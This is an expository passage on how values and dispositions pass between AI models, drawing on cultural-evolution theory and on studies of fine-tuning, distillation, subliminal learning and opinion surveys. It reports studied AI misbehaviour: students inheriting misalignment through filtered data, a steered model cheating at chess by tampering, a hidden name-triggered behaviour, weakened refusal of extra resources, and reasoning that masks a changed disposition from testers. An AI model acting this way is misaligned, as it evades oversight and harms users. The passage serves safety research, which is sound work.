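A changing environment favours copying adults other than one's parents. Just after a change, only someone who has worked out the new conditions has useful behaviour to pass on. A child who learns by imitation probably has a parent who does too, and that parent's behaviour is out of date. In one example, McElreath and Strimling find that copying a parent just after a change yields the new behaviour one time in ten, and copying another adult two times in ten. For the model in which behaviour affects births, their formal analysis shows that if learning for oneself reduces fertility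 by 7%, copying parents is favoured when the environment changes in fewer than 7% of generations. Their simulations suggest that the true threshold is somewhat lower.

Something similar holds for AI, though a predecessor's success is evidence only about what its developer measured. After a change in the law or in the tools agents use, recent text could be a better guide than an older model. But developers, rather than natural selection, decide how AI models learn, so these results are better read as advice than as a forecast.

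McElreath and Strimling also speculate that learning from parents may offer partial protection against harmful beliefs. A belief that spreads among unrelated people can thrive by leading its holders to promote it, even when it harms them, whereas one that passes only from parent to child depends on its holders having children. By the same reasoning, a value could spread between agents through messages without being good for their users, or even for the agents' tasks.

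### Is horizontal fast and vertical conservative?

People often summarize the theory by calling horizontal transmission fast and vertical transmission conservative. Kandler and colleagues tested this with neutral traits, none of which was better or easier to copy than another, and measured how long a variant remained the most common. Change was slowest under vertical transmission, faster under oblique, and fastest under horizontal.

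But their simulation gave the modes unequal opportunities for change. Everyone received a parent's variant at birth. A vertical trait could change only through a copying error at that moment, while the other traits had, on average, up to five more chances to change over a lifetime. Vertical transmission was slow because it offered the fewest chances to change. When contacts and copying errors were rare, the modes gave indistinguishable results.

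Diversity at a single moment was also poor evidence of how variants spread. Even with frequent contact and frequent errors, its ranges under vertical and horizontal transmission overlapped by 84%, while the ranges for how long a variant remained the most common did not overlap. To learn how a value spread among AI models, a researcher therefore needs successive versions of the models or a record of their messages.

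The predicted speed also depends largely on the length of a generation. *An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2024) argues that biological kinship is not strictly relevant to cultural evolution, and that people usually express an idea long before they could raise a child. Transmission from parents looks much less slow when it is measured in acts of copying rather than years. Kinship can still affect the pace of change, because siblings and cousins may know much the same things as one's parents. Hewlett and colleagues therefore suggest that unrelated peers are a more likely source of innovations. By the same reasoning, copies of one AI model have little new to pass on to one another.

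The slogan also depends on an assumption about bias. If neither parents nor peers favour a trait, neither route changes its share on average, however often peers meet. With the strongest possible bias, where one parent with the trait is always enough to pass it on (*B* = 2), a vertically transmitted trait spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in only nine generations. And if peers favour the established behaviour, frequent contact keeps it in place, so horizontal transmission can be conservative too.

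Vertical transmission is conservative only when copying is faithful. In the one-parent example, a trait that every model once had fell to 59% in 11 generations without any influence from peers. Learning from parents also doesn't keep groups distinct. McElreath and Strimling point out that a small amount of migration is enough to make groups alike. Training on a rival developer's model is a form of migration.

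For AI, the slogan should hold when successors copy their predecessors closely, agents have many contacts within one model generation, some agents already have the value, the others tend to adopt it, and they keep it until the next round. The table lists the predictions for each mode and what would count as evidence against each one.

| Mode | One step | Speed | Stability | Evidence against the prediction |
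|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, one parent | One model generation | Slow in calendar time | High from one version to the next, but small losses add up | Successors resemble their predecessors no more than they resemble unrelated models |
| Vertical, several parents | One model generation | An S-shaped curve if mixed parentage favours the value; no average change otherwise | Depends on bias, and on chance when there are few parents | A rare value spreads reliably without any bias towards it |
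| Oblique, from human text | One round of training | As slow as the shared body of text changes | High, with models from different developers pulled towards the same level | Models trained on the same text grow steadily apart, with no difference in their other training |
| Horizontal | One round of messages | Fast if agents have many contacts and favour the value | Low once contexts end, unless something stores the value | Agents ignore their peers after many rounds, or keep a new value after losing every record of it |

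## What do successor models inherit from their predecessors?

In the one-parent equation, a successor keeps most of its predecessor's traits and loses a few in each generation. How many it keeps may depend on whether the developer continues training the predecessor's weights, trains the successor on its answers, or uses it to judge the successor's answers. (Preferences can also pass through data that never mentions them, which is harder to detect.)

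### Further training of the same weights

When a developer trains an existing model further, the successor starts as an exact copy, with all of its predecessor's dispositions. How much it inherits depends on how many of those dispositions remain when training ends.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on medical advice. The share of advice that was subtly harmful ranged from none to all across the copies. The copies then answered 180 questions that offered them more resources, access or independence than their task needed.

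Training on correct medical advice had little effect. Qwen declined such offers 1.1 percentage points more often than before and Llama 2.2 points less often, and either change could be noise. The copy of Llama trained on entirely harmful advice declined them 30.6 points less often than the copy trained on correct advice, although the questions were not about medicine.

Qwen's results depended on whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering. After training on advice that was three-quarters harmful, its rate fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30.4 points with reasoning off. The weights were the same in both tests, so the disposition had changed, but reasoning kept most of the change out of the answers. A developer who tested this model only with reasoning on could build a successor from it without noticing the change.

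Kaplan altered these models on purpose, so we can infer little about ordinary updates from the size of the effect. But Kaplan also cites earlier work in which even harmless training data weakened a model's safety training.

Further training may leave a base model's habits of judgment largely in place. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which a number mentioned in passing pulls a later estimate towards it. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two sets of instructions and answers that other developers had used to fine-tune them, and repeated each pairing three times with different random seeds.

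Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. Separation between groups was measured on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean cleaner separation. Grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups were far from distinct. The pattern also appeared in Llama-2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

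*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found stronger biases in models trained to follow instructions, which made that training look like the source. The later experiment suggests that the training mostly brings out tendencies the base model already had. Cognitive biases are not values, though some, such as favouring one's own group, come close.

### A predecessor's answers as training data

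Stated opinions seem easier to change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on answers written by earlier OpenAI models. One dataset, WildChat, came from people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and the other, Alpaca, contained answers to machine-written tasks. At intervals during training, the study asked the models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to class each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

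Training on WildChat made the models more neutral. The smallest Llama model's share of neutral replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised its share of supportive replies by 15 percentage points. Both changes matched the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers normally use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so any views on immigration it picks up are unintended.

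Closely related OpenAI models wrote both sets, yet the students turned out different. A student evidently learns the stances in the particular answers the developer collected, rather than all of its teacher's values. Those answers depend partly on what people asked.

So the base model mattered more for cognitive biases, and the training answers mattered more for opinions. One plausible explanation is that further training overwrites what its examples cover and leaves much of the rest unchanged. Conversations often touch on immigration, but few instruction datasets train a model to ignore an irrelevant number. Kaplan's result with harmful medical advice doesn't fit this explanation, because the advice changed choices unrelated to medicine.

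### A predecessor as judge

In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model decides how they apply in each case. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains a model on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices replace people's ratings of harmlessness in reinforcement learning.

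AI judges have since become common. According to Bhatia and colleagues, models often write the answers in widely used preference data, and a ready-made reward model scores them. The researchers tested two popular datasets on models that had already learned their stances from example answers. An AI model had rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and people had rated those in HH-RLHF.

Stances mostly changed little with both preference datasets. The preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the ratings carried little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues call the remaining changes minimal, but not all of them were small. With UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 1 point under one training method and by 27 points under another, which is more than the 15 points that Alpaca added on immigration.

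In a further experiment, the researchers had a model write one answer in favour and one against for each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some students to prefer the answers in favour and others to prefer those against, as if two judges with opposite values had marked the same pairs.

The outcome depended on the training method. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, left views on immigration almost unchanged in both cases. Relaxing the penalty allowed larger changes. DPO, which trains the student directly on the pairs, greatly strengthened support in students that already leaned that way, but moved students only part of the way towards opposition. A judge can therefore pass on values if the answers it compares differ in values and the training method allows the student's views to change.

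### Two million models and their family trees

These experiments follow one or two steps of descent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces much longer lines using the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can tag it with the name of the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members in five generations.

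To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata, a short record of its licence, languages, task and other labels, as its DNA. They counted the terms in each record, gave more weight to rare terms, and calculated how similar two models' records were. They compared only fine-tuned models and their parents, leaving out merged and compressed models. Five other measures, some based on the models' documentation, gave the same overall result.

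Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because each child would differ from the parent only by its own errors but from its sibling by both sets.

Even when siblings change in a common direction, the changes have to be frequent for siblings to match each other more often than they match their parent. Suppose each child independently replaces a trait with the same new one with probability *m*. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*, and two siblings match with probability (1 − *m*)² + *m*². The second probability is larger only if *m* is above one half. If 70% of children make the change, siblings match 58% of the time, but parent and child match only 30% of the time.

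Siblings may also match because the same person uploaded them. Large families dominate the averages, since a parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 sibling pairs.

Laufer and colleagues also found that individual traits tended to change in one direction:

- **Licences** changed in about 15% of cases, usually from commercial or restrictive terms to more permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence.
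- **Languages** narrowed from many to a few, and most often to English alone.
- **Documentation** shrank to about half the parent's length on average, and about 30% of descendants had text that mentioned automatic generation.

If 15% of child models lost a licence in each generation and none regained it, only about 20% of models would still have it after ten generations.

None of these traits is a value, however. The person who uploads a model chooses its licence, and a model labelled as English may still produce good French. The study shows that developers' choices can move whole families of models in the same direction. Behavioural tests would be needed to find out whether values change in a similar way.

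### The same test on successive versions

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 models the same value survey, with 150,000 queries per model. It scored the answers on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and compared them with answers from about 95,000 people. The table shows four OpenAI models in order of release, then two models from Chinese developers. People average 0.527 on the distance scale.

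| Model | Three strongest values | Distance from the human average | Spread of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 1.079 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | Stimulation, universalism, achievement | 0.952 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction | 1.027 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | 0.974 | 0.150 |
| Kimi K2 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 0.945 | 0.147 |
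| DeepSeek Chat | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement | 0.920 | 0.192 |

Stimulation, the taste for novelty and excitement, comes first in every OpenAI model and in the two Chinese models. Kimi K2 also has the same top three values as GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the same order. On this coarse measure, OpenAI's later models resemble its earlier ones no more than unrelated models do, which counts against the prediction for vertical transmission.

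Zhang and colleagues also conclude that values become more concentrated with each generation, citing the models from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Their figures don't show a steady trend, since the spread of answers was wider for GPT-5 than for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Survey answers may also be too shallow to count as values. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift each of the ten values in two small models. In 13 of the 20 cases, changing the prompt shifted the value enough to pass their threshold. They concluded that only one case would require new pretraining.

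Other comparisons have found changes ranging from slight to sharp. *Value Portrait* (2025) found only small differences between three versions of GPT-4o, with a gradual decline in four values, including universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence. It also found a sharp shift between versions of Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral.

*The Moving Target* (2026) audited three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. It reports that scores on trustworthiness tests changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from noise. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse, so the audit gives little sign of the one-way drift that Laufer and colleagues found in licences.

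Some of the difference between versions arises because a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude models that received identical moral questions two to four weeks apart gave the same answers 97.5–98.8% of the time. A GPT model retested after a few days did so only 85.6% of the time. A ten-point difference between two versions could therefore be meaningful for one developer's models but fall within the normal inconsistency of another's.

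Version numbers can also mislead. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and Kaplan cites a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months. Conversely, a developer may keep the brand but pretrain a new version from scratch, so that it inherits none of the old weights.

Successors are usually also more capable, which may change their values for reasons unrelated to descent. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that as models become more capable, their moral judgments differ more from one another's and from people's.

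### Telling a parent from a library

Kimi K2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo may have the same strongest values because their developers trained them on much of the same text. Shared training text could equally explain any resemblance between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.

Human families pose the same problem, and McElreath and Strimling give language as an example. Children usually speak their parents' language, but they also learn it eagerly from other people. Researchers who study personality find little or no resemblance between parents and children beyond what genetics explains.

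Following many models over many years would be of limited help in telling vertical from oblique transmission. Kandler and colleagues could tell vertical from horizontal transmission by how long a variant remained the most common, but this measure worked less well for vertical and oblique transmission. The ranges for those two modes overlapped by 39%, while the limit for telling two modes apart was 20%.

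We need to distinguish between these same two modes to tell whether a value came from a predecessor or from human text. The simulations also assumed a complete record of the most common variant, which nobody has for AI models. Kandler and colleagues recommend using such data to rule out unlikely modes rather than to identify the true one.

An experiment can do better by varying the predecessor and the text separately. Suppose predecessor A often flatters users and predecessor B rarely does. A researcher trains four successors, one for each combination of predecessor and text, and measures how often each flatters. The results below are invented.

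| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor A | 55% | 45% |
| Predecessor B | 35% | 25% |

Replacing predecessor B with predecessor A raises the average from 30% to 50%, while replacing text 2 with text 1 raises it from 35% to 45%. The predecessor therefore has twice the effect of the text. If only the text mattered, the rows for A and B would be identical. The researcher would need to repeat each combination with several random seeds, because chance alone can change a model's behaviour.

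In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the base model is the predecessor and the instruction data is the text. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit biases vertically, through their base model's weights. It doesn't show how the base model acquired them. The two base models, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the biases might not all come from human text.

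To settle that, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on different bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too costly. Outsiders can't run even the cheaper experiment on GPT-5, because OpenAI has not released its weights or training data.

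## Can a model pass on a preference through data that never mentions it?

The students in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment picked up views on immigration from answers about immigration, so a developer could have traced those views by reading the answers. But reading the training data does not always reveal where a preference came from. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers.

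### Owls and numbers

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They instructed a teacher model to love an animal and think about it all the time, then asked it to continue short lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They then asked the copy for its favourite animal in 50 wordings. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

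Because training on any numbers might change a model's answers, the standard control is a student trained on numbers that the same model wrote without the instruction. These students do not acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues also tried to pass the preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, but failed. If the numbers had referred to owls in a code that any model could learn, the Qwen student should have acquired the preference too.

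Cloud and colleagues also found that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The teachers had learned to give harmful answers about medicine or sport, and gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions, compared with 6.7% for the ordinary model. They then answered harmless questions on many topics, and a filter removed any answer that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time.

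Some of that effect may come from faintly bad advice that the filter missed. Solutions to maths problems leave less room for bad advice, and students trained on them reached only 25.6%, although they saw six times as many examples. That is still almost four times the ordinary rate.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues use a theorem about models that start from the same weights to explain why transmission failed between GPT-4.1 and Qwen. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which each model takes one training step.

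Suppose a small step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. For some input, let the matrix *J* describe how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T. If the student takes one step to reduce the square of that difference, its weights change by

Δ_S = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the directions of the two changes, we multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

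Δ_T · Δ_S = η|*J*Δ_T|²

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher's direction. If the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, the student moves partly in that direction. This holds whatever the input is about. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, a small enough student step towards the teacher's numbers will also increase the student's preference for owls or leave it unchanged.

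A toy model with two weights, both starting at 1, shows how this happens. Its liking for owls equals the first weight, and the number it writes equals the sum of the two. Training raises the teacher's first weight to 1.2, so the teacher writes 2.2 instead of 2. A student that starts with the original weights and learns to write 2.2 raises both to 1.1, because each contributes equally to the sum. Its liking for owls has grown half as much as the teacher's. In a model with a different starting point, the weights that affect its numbers might have nothing to do with owls.

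*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem describes the student's first step near the shared starting point, and guarantees nothing about long training once the teacher has moved far from that point. The theorem also does not directly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, since that teacher's weights are still the same as the student's.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that case. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction. Adding the same shift, called a steering vector, to a model without the instruction has much the same effect. Students trained on the teacher's numbers acquire a similar shift. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, nearly all the effect on the student disappeared.

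This account also predicts some failures. For four of the sixteen animals tested in Qwen, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either. Different models represent cats with different internal directions, which would explain why a preference for cats rarely passes between them.

### Is cheap fine-tuning to blame?

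Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. Nief and colleagues found that transfer first grew and then shrank as they raised the rank. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. They found no transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

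The effect also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers had been given the default instructions it saw in training, which begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of the adapters.

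Feng (2026) replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that the earlier experiments used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, at every rank, although the best rate depends on the rank. With a tuned rate and 250,000 examples instead of 10,000, preferences transferred at every rank. Full fine-tuning came close to the same level as the number of examples approached a million. The examples had to be distinct, since 40 passes through the original 10,000 produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800.

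In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also obtained the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M. Adapters are therefore not the cause, though the effect appears with much less data when they are used. This matters in practice because many commercial fine-tuning services use adapters.

The point about context is harder to dismiss, because a preference that vanishes when the instructions change is too narrow to count as a value. But matching instructions can't always be necessary, since Tang and colleagues worked with base models that had no such instructions.

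### Close relatives and strangers

Tang and colleagues also tested how much a teacher and student need to have in common. Two models can share the random weights that pretraining starts from, the pretraining text, the order of that text, all of these or none. The researchers trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, under many settings, and compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students. The table shows the share of runs in which the student beat every control, and the size of the gains in those runs, in percentage points.

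| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
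| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Preferences can therefore pass between models with different initial weights, data, sizes and architectures. Among Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the gains were usually tiny. The medians understate how much better transfer works between related models, because they leave out 81% of the runs between these unrelated Pythia models and only 3% of the runs within the same model. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

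In the Pythia family, sharing initial weights helped transmission more than sharing the order of the training data. But in the OLMo family, transmission was much weaker between different models than between copies of the same model, and different models with the same initial weights did no better than models with nothing in common.

Larger models show the same contrast between students from the teacher's family and students from another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a different adapter. A student built on Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised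 its accuracy to 80.9%.

This adds a condition to vertical transmission. We counted as a parent any earlier model that a developer deliberately trains on, whoever owns it, but whether a model inherits preferences that its training data never mentions depends on shared weights rather than a shared brand. A start-up that trains on a rival's answers should expect its model to inherit much of what is expressed in those answers and little else. A company that trains a model on answers from another version of the same base model may also pass on preferences that the answers don't express.

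### What carries the signal

A teacher's preference can change how often it writes each number. To test whether that was enough to pass on the preference, Tang and colleagues counted the first number in each of a teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random in the same proportions, so that their order carried no information. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had shuffled a teacher's numbers across its replies, which greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The share of the signal that lies in the frequencies rather than the sequence evidently varies from model to model.

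Other researchers, whose work Blank and colleagues summarise, traced the signal to a few places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. That fits Feng's finding about repetition, because only new lists add more such places.

Preferences can also pass through distillation on probabilities. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student continue ordinary passages of text, and removed any that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. The teacher only supplied its probabilities for each possible next word, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. Preferences now passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the student gained more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

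Much of this apparent exception to the rule about kinship has a simple explanation. A teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" and related words a slightly higher probability even in a passage about something else, and the student is trained on those probabilities. Leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced the effect within a single model but did not eliminate it. Between a small Pythia model and a larger one, the effect almost disappeared. At least for that pair, the student had been learning from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which any model with the same vocabulary can use.

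A filter that checks only the text would miss this. Askin and colleagues found the same weakness with misaligned teachers. When the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it, the student's rate of misaligned answers reached 67.2%, higher than when it imitated the teacher's filtered answers.

Ordinary prose can also carry attitudes between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to pass favorable attitudes toward Catholicism, New York City and Stalin from one model family to another. Prose can convey an attitude through tone, emphasis and choice of detail, so much more of it remains after explicit mentions of the subject are removed than in a list of numbers.

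### Good teachers and good learners

The ability to transmit a preference is different from the ability to pick one up. Tang and colleagues compared saved versions of the same Pythia model from different points in its pretraining, using each as both teacher and student. One version from a little over halfway through was a better teacher than student. The numbers it generated produced a stronger preference in later versions than in that version itself.

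A teacher can transmit a preference through numbers only if the preference affects the numbers it writes and learning those numbers affects the student's preferences. These two effects depend on different links inside the model, which may form at different times in pretraining. Tang and colleagues could predict most of the results by giving each version of the model a teaching score and a learning score, multiplying the teacher's teaching score by the student's learning score, and correcting for how close together the two versions were in training. In the experiments with probabilities, the ability to teach appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 steps of pretraining and the ability to learn after 2,000 to 4,000.

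A developer who trains a copy of a model on the model's own output and sees no change could easily conclude, wrongly, that the output is safe. The copy may have been a poor learner, and another model trained on the same output might still pick up a preference.

Asking the teacher about its preferences isn't enough to predict how strongly it will pass them on, either. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to love bears using documents written in the first person, and others using documents written in the third person. The teachers trained on first-person documents had the stronger preference but passed on less of it.

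### Emerald teachers and green students

Sometimes a student learns something close to the teacher's preference rather than the preference itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal from lists of 30, and measured how the student's probability of giving each answer on the list changed. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of those, both answers came from the same group, such as shades of green, so a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald.

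Early in training, the probabilities of related answers tended to rise together, and then one rose further than the others. With a teacher that preferred vermilion, the student's probability of answering "vermilion" rose by about 17%, while its probability of answering "red" grew more than 50,000-fold from a tiny starting value. All of these students had the same base model as their teachers, so a student can learn a related preference instead of the teacher's even when they share a base model.

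The student may also pick up the subject of a preference more reliably than the attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared teachers that loved crimson with teachers that hated it. Students of the crimson-loving teachers named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of the crimson-hating teachers. But even the second group gave crimson a higher probability than the untrained model did. When the researchers showed the students unrelated images, both groups' internal representations moved towards crimson by similar amounts.

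Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's equations count a trait as either present or absent in the child, so they would treat a change from vermilion to red as one trait lost and another gained. A similar change in values could be serious. A teacher that cares about honesty might produce a student that cares about seeming frank, and a test for honesty alone would show only that the value had weakened.

### From owls to values

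A favourite animal is a poor stand-in for a value because the choice has no consequences. The test is also narrow, since its fifty prompts all ask the same question in different words. Feng used a somewhat broader test, asking students to tell a short story, and found that the teacher's animal appeared in the stories too.

In a test closer to actual conduct, Dubiński and colleagues altered the internal activity of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model so that it cheated at a chess game that a player can win only by tampering. Students trained on this teacher's number lists, along with the teacher's probabilities for each number, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unaltered model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers.

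In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on its numbers, students did the same for 23.5% of such prompts but never for prompts with men's names, so a test that used only men's names would have missed the behavior.

These results extend the animal experiments to larger models and more complex behaviour, but Dubiński and colleagues present them as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. The main results relied on the teacher's probabilities. When the student was trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote, the French habit needed 50 times as much data, peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Cheating in one game is also much narrower than a general willingness to cheat.

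Nief and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in large commercial models, GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not reveal how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used adapters. Developers also train real models on data that are larger and more varied than lists of numbers, and that may relate to the behaviour in question. Dubiński and colleagues think this could strengthen the effect, but they did not test it.

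Askin and colleagues' results are the best guide to how much of a broad disposition passes from teacher to student, because they measured misalignment across several kinds of question. Their Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 76.6 percentage points more often than the ordinary model. Students kept about two-thirds of that excess when trained on filtered everyday answers, and about a quarter when trained on maths solutions. If each later generation kept the same fraction, a third-generation student would have 29% of the original excess with everyday answers and less than 2% with maths solutions.

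In the same study, aligned teachers were more effective and brought misaligned students almost back to normal, perhaps because the models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. Hidden transmission of misalignment is therefore a serious risk from one model to the next, but it would probably fade over several generations unless something kept renewing it.

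## Whose opinions do language models mirror?

Human text is the main source of the values passed down to every language model. Researchers can compare a model's survey answers with those of different human groups to see which group's opinions it matches most closely. A close match doesn't prove that the model learned from that group's writing, but it narrows down the likely sources of the model's opinions.

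### Measuring the distance

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out a method that many later studies build on. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter. They then excluded the option of refusing to answer, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%, and compared the resulting distribution with the share of people in a group who chose each answer.

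Suppose the question is how much you trust scientists. The figures below are invented.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Group X | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Group Y | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% |

The distance between two rows is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps. To turn the model's row into group X's, we move 10% of the answers one step to the left and 10% one step to the right, so the distance is 0.2. The distance to group Y is 0.85. The greatest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, so we divide each distance by 3 and subtract the result from 1. This gives the model a similarity of 0.93 to group X and 0.72 to group Y. A study averages these scores over all its questions.

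Statisticians call this the Wasserstein distance. It accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone in a group said they trusted scientists "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would be one step away, and a model that always chose "not at all" would be three steps away. A measure that only counted exact matches would treat the two models as equally wrong.

A model can also score well without favoring any answer. One that gave each answer 25% would score 0.90 with group X and 0.78 with group Y.

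### The first two surveys

Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The differences were small. The base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, which helps explain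 why it matched both groups less well. All nine models matched poorly with people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. It tested one model from Anthropic on 2,556 questions from two international surveys, using a measure that ignores the order of the answers. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

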